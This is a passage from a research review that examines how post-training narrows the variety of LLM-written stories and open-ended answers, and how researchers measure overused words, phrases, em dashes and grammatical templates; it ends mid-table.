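Of these tasks, story writing is the closest to the prose that readers complain about, and in both Olmo 3 lines, stories lost the most variety during SFT. The lexical scores in the previous section showed that the final models used more varied wording than the base model, but their stories were much more similar in content. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of distinct stories in a set of 16, fell from 6.9 to 2.6.

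GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the final models' stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. Most of this improvement was also present by the end of SFT, when the figures were 97% for Think and 93% for Instruct. These comparisons don't establish that stories must become less varied to become better. Base models often ramble or repeat themselves when asked for a story, so a model could improve on them a great deal without its stories converging on a few plots. The judge also compared only two stories at a time, so it could not penalize a model for producing the same story sixteen times.

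Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used a different measure, the predictability of each story to another language model. They took checkpoints from two families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, and had each write 20 stories for each of ten prompts. A "reader" model then went through every story and assigned a probability to each token that came next. The surprise score is

surprise = average over the story's tokens of −ln(probability of the token)

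A lower score means a more predictable story. Each story needs to be scored with its writing prompt placed before it. Otherwise the opening words of any story are hard to predict, and short texts look original merely because they are short. Before this correction, a one-word story, "Silence", scored 6.2.

Each family's stories were scored for surprise using the other family's base model. Zephyr's base stories scored 2.11, which is like choosing among about eight equally likely tokens at each step. After SFT, the score was 1.58, or about five tokens. OLMo-2's stories became 9% less surprising after SFT. Preference tuning did not lower the score further in either family.

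The result was different when the models scoring the stories came from the same family as the model that generated them. Nik Khah and Bahreini subtracted each story's surprise under the family's base model from its surprise under the final model, so a lower score means that training had made the story more predictable. For OLMo-2, the score was +0.43 for the base model's stories, −0.12 after SFT and −0.57 after DPO. Zephyr's scores fell in the same order. A model's own stories are less surprising to it, which exaggerates the difference between the first and last checkpoints, but neither scoring model had generated OLMo-2's SFT or DPO stories.

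Preference tuning therefore kept changing the stories after they had stopped becoming more predictable to an outside model. Some of this change was towards a style that chatbots share, since the later stories were also more familiar to the other family's trained model. But about two thirds of the change in OLMo-2 and a little under half of the change in Zephyr was specific to the family. SFT may have made the stories more conventional in general, while DPO strengthened each family's distinctive style.

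The surprise score measures predictability rather than variety, so a model that told the same very strange story every time would score high with no variety. The stories in this experiment were also short, limited to 220 tokens, and came from only two families of small models.

If post-training made models prefer predictable prose, a trained judge might favour trained writers for that reason alone, which could explain the 97% win rate. Nik Khah and Bahreini tested this in the same experiment by having every checkpoint judge pairs of stories from the other family. When they asked which story was better, training increased the estimated preference for the more predictable story by less than one percentage point, though the increase could be as large as about 5 points for the pairs that differed most. Even 5 points would be too small to explain a 97% win rate, although GPT-4.1 mini may behave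 differently from these smaller judges.

The wording of the question mattered much more. When asked which text was "more creative", none of the trained judges reliably chose a story over a scrambled copy of its words, and Zephyr's SFT checkpoint chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time. When asked which text was better, all of them reliably chose the story.

### Lost variety and lost mistakes

Some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes. Sixteen attempts at a sum may contain nine different wrong answers, and a model that learns to get the sum right will lose them all. If most of the lost variety consists of mistakes, there is little reason to regret losing it.

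Where a computer can check the answers, researchers can test this by measuring variety twice, once among all the answers and once among the correct ones. The share of the loss that mistakes cannot explain is roughly

remaining share = drop in variety among correct answers / drop in variety among all answers

The table applies this to the scores that Karouzos and colleagues published for the base model and the final Instruct model.

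| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The objection is nearly right for HumanEval, where the base model rarely wrote a working program and most of its variety came from failures. It is mostly wrong for the other three tasks. For MBPP, the study's text gives the share not due to mistakes as 38%, but its scores imply about 62%, so the 38% is probably the share that is due to mistakes.

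The calculation is approximate. Measuring variety among correct answers requires at least two per prompt, and a weak model produces that many mainly on easy prompts. The two columns of correct answers may therefore cover different prompts.

Variety among correct answers can also be useful. A common way to improve accuracy is to ask a model the same question many times and take the most frequent answer. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that each solved about 49% of a set of algebra problems on a single attempt. The model with twice as much variety among its correct answers gained 15 percentage points from this kind of voting, while the other gained 7.

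Preference-tuned models score higher on Shypula and colleagues' count of distinct working programs. This doesn't conflict with the results for Olmo 3, because a model can raise its count by making fewer mistakes as well as by producing more varied programs. Shypula and colleagues' results also depend on the kind of variety measured. Preference-tuned models wrote code that varied less in wording and structure but no less in what it did, while their stories varied more in wording.

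No program can check whether a story is correct, so the objection is harder to test for fiction, but there is some reason to take it seriously. Nik Khah and Bahreini raised the temperature of Zephyr's final model to get less predictable stories. They then read four of these and four ordinary stories for the same prompts, without knowing which were which, and scored each for coherence from 1 to 5. The higher-temperature stories scored 2, 3, 4 and 4, while the ordinary ones all scored 5. Despite the higher temperature, the story that scored 3 was more predictable than the ordinary story for the same prompt. Eight stories from one model are too few to settle the question, but they show why a study of variety in fiction needs human readers as well as a diversity score.

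### Does post-training change style at all?

Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, disputes the idea that post-training creates the recognisable AI style. The study counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models. For each feature it calculated

amplification = rate in the model's text / rate in a large collection of mostly human text

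A value of 1 means the model uses the feature as often as the collection does. The table gives the average across the features for four base models and the assistants built from them.

| Model | Base | Assistant | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if post-training had no effect. None of the four p-values is below 0.05, the usual threshold, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training does not make the divergence worse. This conclusion is too strong, because the average more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and a test can easily miss a real effect in data this noisy.

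A few extreme values dominate these averages. OLMo's assistant used headings about 2,097 times as often as its comparison text, and that one feature accounts for roughly 87 of the model's 104.6 average. Headings were also about 800 times rarer in OLMo's comparison text than in the collection used for most other models, perhaps because the two collections store web pages differently. Comparing the logarithms of the ratios, feature by feature, would keep one unusual value from dominating the result. A confidence interval would then show how large an effect is consistent with the data.

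Mahapatra's explanation for the style is still worth testing. All 15 prompts asked for expository writing, such as an analysis of remote work, while the comparison text included every kind of document. Essays contain more headings and more uses of "in conclusion" than the average web page, so even a perfect imitation of human essays would score as distorted on this measure. Comparing the models' output with human essays on the same topics would remove this problem.

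Some habits may also begin before post-training. In the study, a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, had the highest rate of "delve into", at about 178 times the rate in the comparison text. The exact ratio means little because the phrase appeared only around 18 times in 30 million tokens of comparison text, but the result is a reason to include the base model when looking for the source of a habit.

Mahapatra also argues that developers should correct the style during base training, by rewarding the model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The strongest version of this reward made a small model's four-word phrases much more varied. But it also raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, from 48 to 787, so the more varied phrases may be nonsense.

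This study measured how far the models' average style was from the comparison text, rather than how much their outputs varied, so its results are compatible with the losses of variety in Olmo 3. A model could use far too many headings both before and after post-training and still lose most of the variety in the text beneath them.

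## How to measure sameness in stories and open-ended answers

Embedding scores can show that a model's stories are alike in content, but not whether they share a character, setting, plot or mood. Researchers have developed separate methods for each.

### Names, settings and professions

The simplest method is to count names and nouns. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) gave five plain prompts, such as "Write a story", to Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a small OLMo 3 model. They ran each prompt 1,000 times per model, for a total of 20,000 stories. Another language model listed each story's character names, places and professions. Hamilton and Mimno kept the 663 words that at least half of the models used, then used a statistical method to find the few that covered the most stories.

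The final list had 11 words, and 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of them. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and the name Elias in 26.5%. The other eight words were Mara, Elara, clockmaker, baker, fisherman, librarian, mayor and conductor. Claude titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

Totals like these can hide differences between models. A name could appear in a quarter of all stories because four models each use it in a quarter of theirs, or because one model uses it in every story. Elias appeared about 10,750 times per million words in Gemini's stories and only 9 times in Claude's. Mara appeared mostly in GPT's stories and Elara mostly in OLMo's. All four models wrote about lighthouses, so their settings overlapped more than their characters' names.

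Hamilton and Mimno also chose the 11 words because they were common in these stories, which exaggerates the difference from human writing. A fairer test would also find the 11 most common words of this kind in human stories and see how many stories those cover. But the choice of words can't explain most of the gap. "Lighthouse" appears in only 0.09% of 272,600 human stories from a Reddit writing forum, though those writers were answering specific prompts.

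### Searching the training data for lighthouses

Models might write about lighthouses because many novels or web stories do. To check, Hamilton and Mimno counted the words in 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021 and in OLMo 3's public training data. They used a classifier to pick out the fiction in that data. The table gives uses per million words.

| Word | Models' stories | Novels | Web fiction | Post-training fiction |
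|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Mara | 5,200 | 3.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| keeper | 1,495 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 10.0 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |

The rates in these sources are all far below the rate in the models' stories. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, about 3.8% contained any of the 11 words. The share was 3.0% in the SFT data, 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the data for reinforcement learning. But the SFT data had far more stories, so it supplied about 70% of the stories that contained at least one of the words.

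The names are some evidence that OLMo picked up the habit in post-training. Elara is the most common of the three names in its post-training fiction, followed by Elias and then Mara. The names have the same frequency ranking in OLMo's own stories, but not in novels or web fiction. Three names is a very small sample, though, and the data for the other companies' models is not public.

The 3.8% figure probably makes the result look more mysterious than it is. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction or answer detailed requests, so they are unlikely to include a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno don't report how often the words appear in answers to requests that simply ask for a story, which would be the more relevant number.

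The higher share in the DPO data is also hard to interpret, because the count included only the preferred answer in each pair. If lighthouses were just as common in the rejected answers, the pairs would not directly train the model to favour them.

Hamilton and Mimno suggest that developers train models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, both common in the post-training stories, and that this leaves the models with inoffensive material such as lighthouses. They did not test this idea or train any models. A direct test of the data's effect would be to remove the stories containing the 11 words, repeat the post-training and check whether the lighthouses disappear. Even if they did, the habit may have started in other language models, which wrote much of OLMo 3's post-training data.

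### Plot events

Stories with different names and settings can still have the same plot. In *Echoes in AI*, Xu, Jojic and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the start of "Give It Up", a very short story by Franz Kafka in which a lost man asks a policeman the way. Kafka's policeman tells the man to give it up and turns away. None of GPT-4's 100 continuations was similar. The policeman said to take the second left in 50 of them and the second right in 18, and 16 mentioned a bakery.

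Xu and colleagues turned this observation into a score. They divide a story into segments of 30 or 50 words, cut it at each point before a given segment, and have a model write 20 new continuations from each cut. GPT-4 then judges whether something like the segment's event happens in each continuation. If p is the share of continuations in which it does,

uniqueness of an event = weighted average over the earlier cuts of −ln(p)

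with more weight on the earliest cuts, where the model has had the fewest hints. An event that appears in half of the continuations from every cut scores 0.7, and one that appears in a single continuation out of 20 scores 3.0.

An event that never appears would score infinity, so the calculation needs a limit. The highest score in the paper's worked example is 13.82, which is −ln(0.000001), so the team apparently replaced zero with one in a million. An event that never appears therefore scores over ten points more than one that appears once. A story's average depends heavily on the value used in place of zero and on the number of continuations.

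Xu and colleagues scored stories based on Reddit prompts and summaries of television episodes. Human stories averaged more than 6 points above LLaMA-3's. When GPT-4 wrote the continuations for LLaMA-3's stories, their scores rose by only 0.6 points for the television plots and 1.6 for the Reddit prompts. GPT-4 was therefore nearly as likely as LLaMA-3 to produce LLaMA-3's plot events, which is good evidence that models from different companies write similar plots.

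The method also detects shared events better than the usual metrics. On 20 pairs of plot segments, GPT-4's judgements correlated at 0.85 with people's, compared with 0.50 for embedding similarity and 0.23 for n-gram diversity. But the method is expensive, at about $7 for a 500-word story.

The comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because the human stories were also scored against continuations written by models. A high score for a human story means models rarely produce its plot. Another person might think of it easily, but testing this would require continuations written by 20 people.

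Xu and colleagues also used the score to measure pace, by looking for sharp falls in uniqueness from one segment to the next. These falls were larger in the models' stories, which often introduced something surprising and then ended quickly without developing it.

### Rhythm, emotion and style

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured changes within stories and linked them to training stages. They used 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker*, 230 from writing workshops and 100 from StoryStar, a website where anyone can publish. They cut each story at four points, from 40% to 90% of the way through, had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model continue it from each point, and compared the continuations with the author's.

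Their measure of rhythm uses the embedding distance between each sentence and the next:

unevenness = standard deviation of the distances / average distance

The score is 0 if every distance is 1, and 0.2 if the distances alternate between 0.8 and 1.2. A story that stays on one subject for a while and then jumps to another scores higher than one that moves by the same amount with every sentence.

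For emotion, a classifier labels each sentence, and the score is the share of sentences with each kind of label. For style, a special embedding model represents how a text is written, largely ignoring its content. The score is the variance in style across the continuations, divided by the variance across the human ones. These are the results for *The New Yorker*:

| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
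|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of rhythm | 0.105 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variance in style | 1.00 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |

The rhythm became more even at both the SFT and DPO stages. To check that this reflected how the stories were arranged, Li and colleagues shuffled the sentences within each continuation. Shuffling reduced unevenness by 0.023 for the human authors but only 0.005 for the final model, so most of the gap between them came from sentence order.

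The base model wrote far more conflict than human writers did. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 37% of the model's sentences after SFT, close to the human 41%, but only 22% after DPO. Fear and sadness did not fall below human levels, so the final model's stories still had some emotion. The classifier that labelled the sentences was right about only 66% of test sentences. Li and colleagues argue that its errors make the gap look smaller, since it labelled both the human and the model text. Their argument assumes that the classifier makes the same errors on both, but they tested it only on literary prose from other sources.

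A change in the prompt could also explain the drop in style variance at SFT. The base model received only the start of the story, while the later checkpoints also received an instruction, in a chat template, to continue in the same style and voice. Li and colleagues checked this by giving the base model the same instruction as plain text. The table shows the variance in style, where human writing again scores 1.

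| Source of the stories | Base, no instruction | Base, with instruction | SFT | DPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 3.02 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Workshops | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| StoryStar | 0.95 | 1.01 | 1.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The base figure for *The New Yorker* is lower than in the earlier table because Li and colleagues recalculated it on matched stories. The instruction alone accounts for most of the apparent effect of SFT on these stories, but it had little effect on the workshop and StoryStar continuations. SFT increased the variance on StoryStar, while DPO reduced it in all three sets. The instruction also didn't make the base model's rhythm more even, so the evidence that SFT affected rhythm is stronger.

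This result differs from the previous section's finding that SFT caused most of the loss of variety in Olmo 3's stories. But that study measured variety of meaning, and a model could lose variety in plot at one stage of training and in style at another. The new result fits Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that DPO kept changing stories after they had stopped becoming more predictable to an outside model.

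Li and colleagues conclude that post-training flattens professional fiction the most, and their emotion scores support this. The final model's share of sentences with conflict, surprise or curiosity was 20 percentage points below the human share for *The New Yorker*, 7 points below for the workshops and 6 points below for StoryStar. The rhythm scores don't follow this pattern, with a gap of 0.023 for *The New Yorker* and 0.025 for StoryStar.

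There is better evidence that the final model wrote much the same way whatever it was continuing. The share of these emotional sentences differed by up to 17.8 points between the three sources in the human writing, but by only 3.3 in the model's, even though Li and colleagues had told it to keep each story's tone and style. Some of the model's distance from *The New Yorker* may be due to the age of the magazine's stories, which go back to 1945. No readers judged the continuations, so the study doesn't show whether people find them flat.

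### Comparing whole stories

Each of these methods measures a part of a story that researchers chose in advance. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026) had judges compare whole stories instead. A judge reads a reference story and two candidates, all written for the same prompt, and picks the candidate whose narrative is closer to the reference. The study used 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, each with two popular human stories of 200 to 300 words and two stories from each of ten models.

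People judged 100 of these groups. When the reference came from one model and the candidates came from a person and a second model, the judges picked the second model's story 91% of the time. When the reference was a human story, they still picked a model's story over another person's 73% of the time, though this result comes from only 11 groups.

An automatic method that agreed with people 82% of the time gave similar results on 53,240 groups. When the reference was a human story, the method chose the second human story 31% of the time. When the reference came from a model, it chose that model's second story between 63% and about 90% of the time.

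A person's story is usually closer to a model's than to another person's, which can happen when the model's story falls between the two. For example, if two people's stories are at 0 and 10 on a line and a model's is at 5, the model's story is 5 away from each of theirs, while theirs are 10 apart. Thennal D K and Hatzel conclude that large models converge on a "mean" narrative, which resembles many individual human stories but lacks the variety among them. The smallest OLMo models' stories also resembled each other, but they were no closer to human stories than human stories were to one another.

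The study also compared three checkpoints of a small OLMo model, taken after SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. It left out the base model because its stories were incoherent. The SFT model's stories were the least alike. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 made them noticeably more varied, but had little effect on the other two models' stories. This is further evidence that DPO narrows fiction in ways that SFT does not.

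*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) studied the structure of 61,608 stories and found that different models' stories depart from human ones in some of the same ways. AI stories had more explicit themes, neater links between cause and effect, and a more chronological order, while human stories varied more in structure. A classifier using only narrative features scored 93.2% at separating human from AI stories, on a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. It also scored 68.4% at identifying which of six sources had written a story, where guessing would give about 17%, so the models' stories are not interchangeable.

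### Similar answers from different companies

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had more than 70 models answer 100 requests from real users 50 times each, including requests for slogans, product descriptions and metaphors. For the 25 models reported in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average embedding similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Models from different companies sometimes used identical phrases. For example, when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

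For comparison, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of only 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that almost any two answers to the same request would score higher, since they share a subject and often a format. They propose a stricter comparison with answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the lowest average similarities between two models in the original study.

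This weakens the original evidence considerably, but some of the effect remains. Only 20% to 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot of the answers from 25 models, Jiang and colleagues saw two groups, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues obtained answers from 43 of the models in the wider study and had another language model label the metaphors. A river appeared in 90% of the answers and weaving in only 3%, so the answers were even more concentrated on a single idea than the two groups suggest. Time is also an unusually favourable example of sameness, since its answers were among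 the least varied across the 12 topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested on newer models. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more cautious and notes that unrelated answers are not a matched baseline.

Jiang and colleagues also pool all 1,250 answers from the 25 models, take the 50 most similar to each other, and count how many models wrote them. If each model had its own distinct answer, the count would be 1. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if it made no difference which model wrote an answer. The actual average was about 8, so the models overlapped substantially, but each model's answers remained somewhat distinct.

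Neither study has human answers to the same requests. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so they might also choose that comparison often. Schaeffer and colleagues collected answers online that were meant to come from people, but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them. Researchers who need a human baseline now have to supervise the writing or use texts from before chatbots became common.

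### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, compared 68 models that 12 companies released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests once. It also suggested unusual uses for ten everyday objects, a standard creativity test called the Alternate Uses Task. The team sorted the models into nine release periods and, within each period, measured the average embedding distance between answers from different companies' models.

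On the Alternate Uses Task, the distance fell from about 0.50 in the earliest period to below 0.40 in the latest. On the 100 ordinary requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. Both trends were downward in all 1,000 repetitions of the analysis, which varied which model represented each company, so their direction doesn't depend on a few unusual models.

The larger fall may partly reflect how newer models write their lists. Patel and colleagues computed a single embedding for each model's whole list of uses and did not control for length. Two lists of 30 uses for a brick will probably share more than two lists of five, even if the first uses they list are no more alike. Asking for a fixed number of uses and comparing them one by one would remove this problem.

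The study also can't show whether each model's own range has narrowed, because it has only one answer per prompt from each model. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 newer models and found an average similarity of 0.805 among answers from the same model. This is about the level Jiang and colleagues reported for older models, although the two studies used different prompts.

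## How to find the words and constructions a model overuses

To find the words and constructions a model overuses, researchers collect human and model texts on the same topics and compare how often each word or construction appears in the two sets. The results can be misleading if the human texts are a poor match for the model's, or if the comparison depends on a handful of rare words.

### Matching the texts

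The most closely matched comparison has a model continue a human text. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, which ranged from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the results with the author's second passage. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained that every model had continued. This design avoids the weakness in Mahapatra's study, which compared models' essays with every kind of document.

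Giving the model only a topic is simpler. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine models wrote on the same topics. Druck works for Graphite, a marketing agency that sells services such as search engine optimisation and so benefits from attention to AI writing. Graphite has released the articles and counts, so others can check its results.

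How much a model appears to overuse a phrase can depend heavily on when the human texts used for comparison were written. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) had models write research papers from the titles and abstracts of real ones. Given 2019 abstracts, GPT-5.6-sol used "rather than" 1.62 times per 1,000 words, about 15 times the rate in the original papers. Given 2026 abstracts, it used the phrase 1.80 times per 1,000 words, only 1.7 times the rate in the originals. The model's rate was similar in both cases, but the 2026 papers used the phrase far more than the 2019 papers, probably because many of their authors had written them with language models.

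Recent text in a prompt can also lead a model to overuse a phrase. GPT-4o used "rather than" 0.08 times per 1,000 words when given 2019 abstracts and 0.28 times when given 2026 abstracts. It may have copied the style of the newer abstracts, though their topics also differed.

### Ratio and difference

One way to compare the rates is the frequency ratio, which Mahapatra called amplification: the model's rate divided by the human rate. The other is to subtract:

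frequency difference = model's rate − human rate

The table applies both to two invented words.

| Word | Human rate | Model's rate | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 1 per million words | 20 per million words | 20 | 19 per million words |
| Common word | 10% of passages | 18% of passages | 1.8 | 8 percentage points |

If each passage has 500 words, the rare word appears in about 0.05% of human passages and 1% of the model's. The common word appears in eight more passages per 100 from the model than from humans. The ratio is more useful for identifying a text's author, because a single use of the rare word is much stronger evidence of the model than a single use of the common one. The difference is a better measure of how the model's writing as a whole has changed.

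Ratios become unreliable when the human count is close to zero. Suppose people use a word twice on average, and the model uses it 40 times, in collections of the same size. The true ratio is 20. By chance, though, a particular human collection has a 14% probability of containing no uses, which would make the measured ratio infinite, a 27% probability of containing one, which would make it 40, and a 9% probability of containing four, which would make it 10. Across these cases, the difference between the two counts would only vary from 36 to 40.

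Reinhart and colleagues avoided infinite ratios by leaving out words that people used less than once per million words, which is about four uses in their human passages. Graphite's published comparison leaves out terms with no human uses. These exclusions could remove the best evidence, since a phrase that appears in hundreds of a model's articles and in no human ones would be more distinctive than anything left on the list. Another solution is to add 0.5 to both counts. With collections of equal size, a word with 40 model uses and no human ones then scores 81, while a word with two model uses and no human ones scores 5.

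A single text can also produce a high ratio. The base version of Llama 3 8B used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because one of its outputs repeated the name 308 times. Counting how many texts contain a word, as well as its total uses, reveals this kind of error. Reading some examples also helps explain a high ratio. The tuned version of the same model overused "continuation" because it sometimes began with "Here is the continuation of the text".

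A search through thousands of phrases will find some differences by chance. To estimate how many, one can split the human texts in half and run the same search on the two halves, where any "tic" it finds is due to chance. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) similarly scales the average gap between a model's passages and human ones by how much two consecutive human passages differ from each other.

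### Words and phrases

In Reinhart and colleagues' texts, GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did, "tapestry" 155 times and "intricate" 119 times. Some overused words were also common overall, with "tapestry" appearing in 23% of GPT-4o's passages and "amidst" in 27%. Novelists use such words too, but GPT-4o also put them in news reports and academic prose. Llama 3 70B Instruct overused some of the same words less heavily, such as "palpable" at 47 times the human rate. The base Llama models' most overused words were mainly names and oddities such as "bananas" and "paperback", which look more like chance results from a few texts than a style.

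A phrase can be a tic even when every word in it is ordinary. *AI Tells* reports that Claude Opus 5 uses "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as humans do. In *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026), "one of the most" appears 2,787 times in a collection of model texts and 870 times in a human one. If the collections are about the same size, the model rate is only 3.2 times the human rate, but the difference is nearly 2,000 extra uses.

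### Em dashes in articles and chat answers

In Druck's articles, Claude Opus 5 used the em dash about as often as human writers did, and GPT-6 Astra used it 88% less often, although many readers treat it as a sign of AI writing. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September 2026 (*Introducing Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026), hardly uses it. Franzen (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*, takes the 99% figure from an update to Graphite's study.

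Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, measured the same two Claude models in chat and posted the results on the social network X on 26 September. The figures below come from IT之家's *AI 写作特征减少* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post.

| Measure | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Em dashes per 1,000 words | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| Semicolons per 1,000 words | 6.10 | 1.64 |
| Average words per sentence | 12.14 | 10.03 |
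| Average words per answer | 453 | 481 |

An average answer from Opus 5 had about seven em dashes, while Opus 5.5 used one em dash for every two or three answers. Ten of Arena's 12 style measures moved in the direction Arena considers an improvement. But menow.fr's *Claude Opus 5.5 écrit moins “comme une IA”* reports that hedging words such as "perhaps" and "probably" became much more common, so the new model may have picked up a new verbal habit while losing others.

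Arena's comparison covers answers from August and September. Unless it had early access to Opus 5.5, it had only a few days of answers from that model, and users may have asked the two models for different things. These limitations are unlikely to explain the 95% fall in em dashes, but they could easily explain the 6% increase in answer length.

Arena's figure of seven em dashes per answer doesn't necessarily contradict Druck's finding that Opus 5 uses them about as often as people do. Druck's figure is a ratio to human articles, while Arena's is a plain rate with no human comparison. Chat answers also often contain lists in which a dash separates each item from its explanation, whereas articles consist mostly of paragraphs. The prompts differed too, since Graphite gave every model one fixed prompt and Arena's users wrote their own. Druck also counts the double hyphen that some people type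 in place of an em dash, which can affect the result. Because a rate from one setting is a poor guide to another, a researcher who wants to compare articles with chat should collect both from the same model and count em dashes by the same rules.

### Grammar

Reinhart and colleagues also used tagging software to count 66 grammatical and rhetorical features in each text. The table lists four that GPT-4o overused, with invented examples.

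| Feature | Example | Ratio to human rate | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | *Smiling at the crowd*, she sat down | 5.3 | 1.38 |
| "That" clause as subject | *That he left* surprised her | 2.6 | 0.77 |
| Nominalisation | *development*, from "develop" | 2.1 | 1.23 |
| Phrasal coordination | *time and effort* | 1.9 | 0.81 |

Cohen's d is the average difference between the paired passages divided by the standard deviation of those differences. "That" clauses have a higher ratio than nominalisations but a lower d, so GPT-4o overused nominalisations more consistently across passages. This overuse makes its prose dense and full of nouns. GPT-4o also used the passive without naming who did the action about half as often as people did, so a model's fingerprint can also include constructions it underuses.

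The base Llama 3 models used most of these features at close to human rates, while the tuned versions differed from people in many of the same ways as GPT-4o. Larger models were no closer to human writing than smaller ones. This is good evidence that post-training changes grammar. But the tuned models had been through several stages of post-training, so isolating the effect of preference tuning requires a different metric, which a later section explains.

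One of the clearest differences between human and model news writing is how often sentences open with a conjunction, as in "But the observation suits him." *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text using formal syntactic theory* (2025) counted 939 such sentences per 25,000 in the human writing and an average of 2,076 in the models' writing, a difference of about 4.5 per 100 sentences. The study also lists constructions that people used more often, such as an opening "As told,". People used that one 2.6 times as often as the models did, but only ten times in 25,000 sentences.

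### Repeated sentence templates

Sequences of parts of speech can reveal overused constructions as well as measure variety. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) searched for the 100 most common sequences, which they called templates. For example, "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class" share a template.

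The study compared models' summaries of film reviews and news articles with summaries written by people. The table covers templates six words long.

| Source | Film summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words | News summaries with a template | Templates per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46% | 4.0 | 36% | 1.3 |
| OLMo-7B | 97% | 4.1 | 91% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 4.1 | 91% | 2.6 |
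| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 15.1 | 83% | 2.4 |

The percentages are far higher for every model than for people, but they don't account for length, and a longer text has more chances to contain a template. Per word, GPT-4o's film summaries contain about as many templates as the human ones, while its news summaries contain twice as many. In reviews of medical evidence, which follow a strict format, people used 4.9 templates per 100 words and GPT-4o used 1.1.

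Between 96% and 98% of OLMo's film summaries contained a template at every temperature and top-p setting that Shaib and colleagues tried. About 75% of OLMo's templates were also among the 50,000 most common sequences in a sample of its pre-training data, compared with 34% of randomly chosen sequences. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the model learned most of its templates before post-training. That is probably true, but patterns that are common in the pre-training data are also common in most English text, and the match doesn't rule out that post-training made the model use them more.

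### "Rather than" and "not X but Y"

Critics often complain that chatbots define things by what they are not. Zamaraeva and colleagues measured two constructions of this kind in papers that models wrote from 2019 abstracts. The Claude models worked from a subset of the abstracts, and the original papers in that subset had slightly different rates. The table gives uses per 1,000 words.

| Source | "Rather than" | "X, not Y" |
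|---|---|---|
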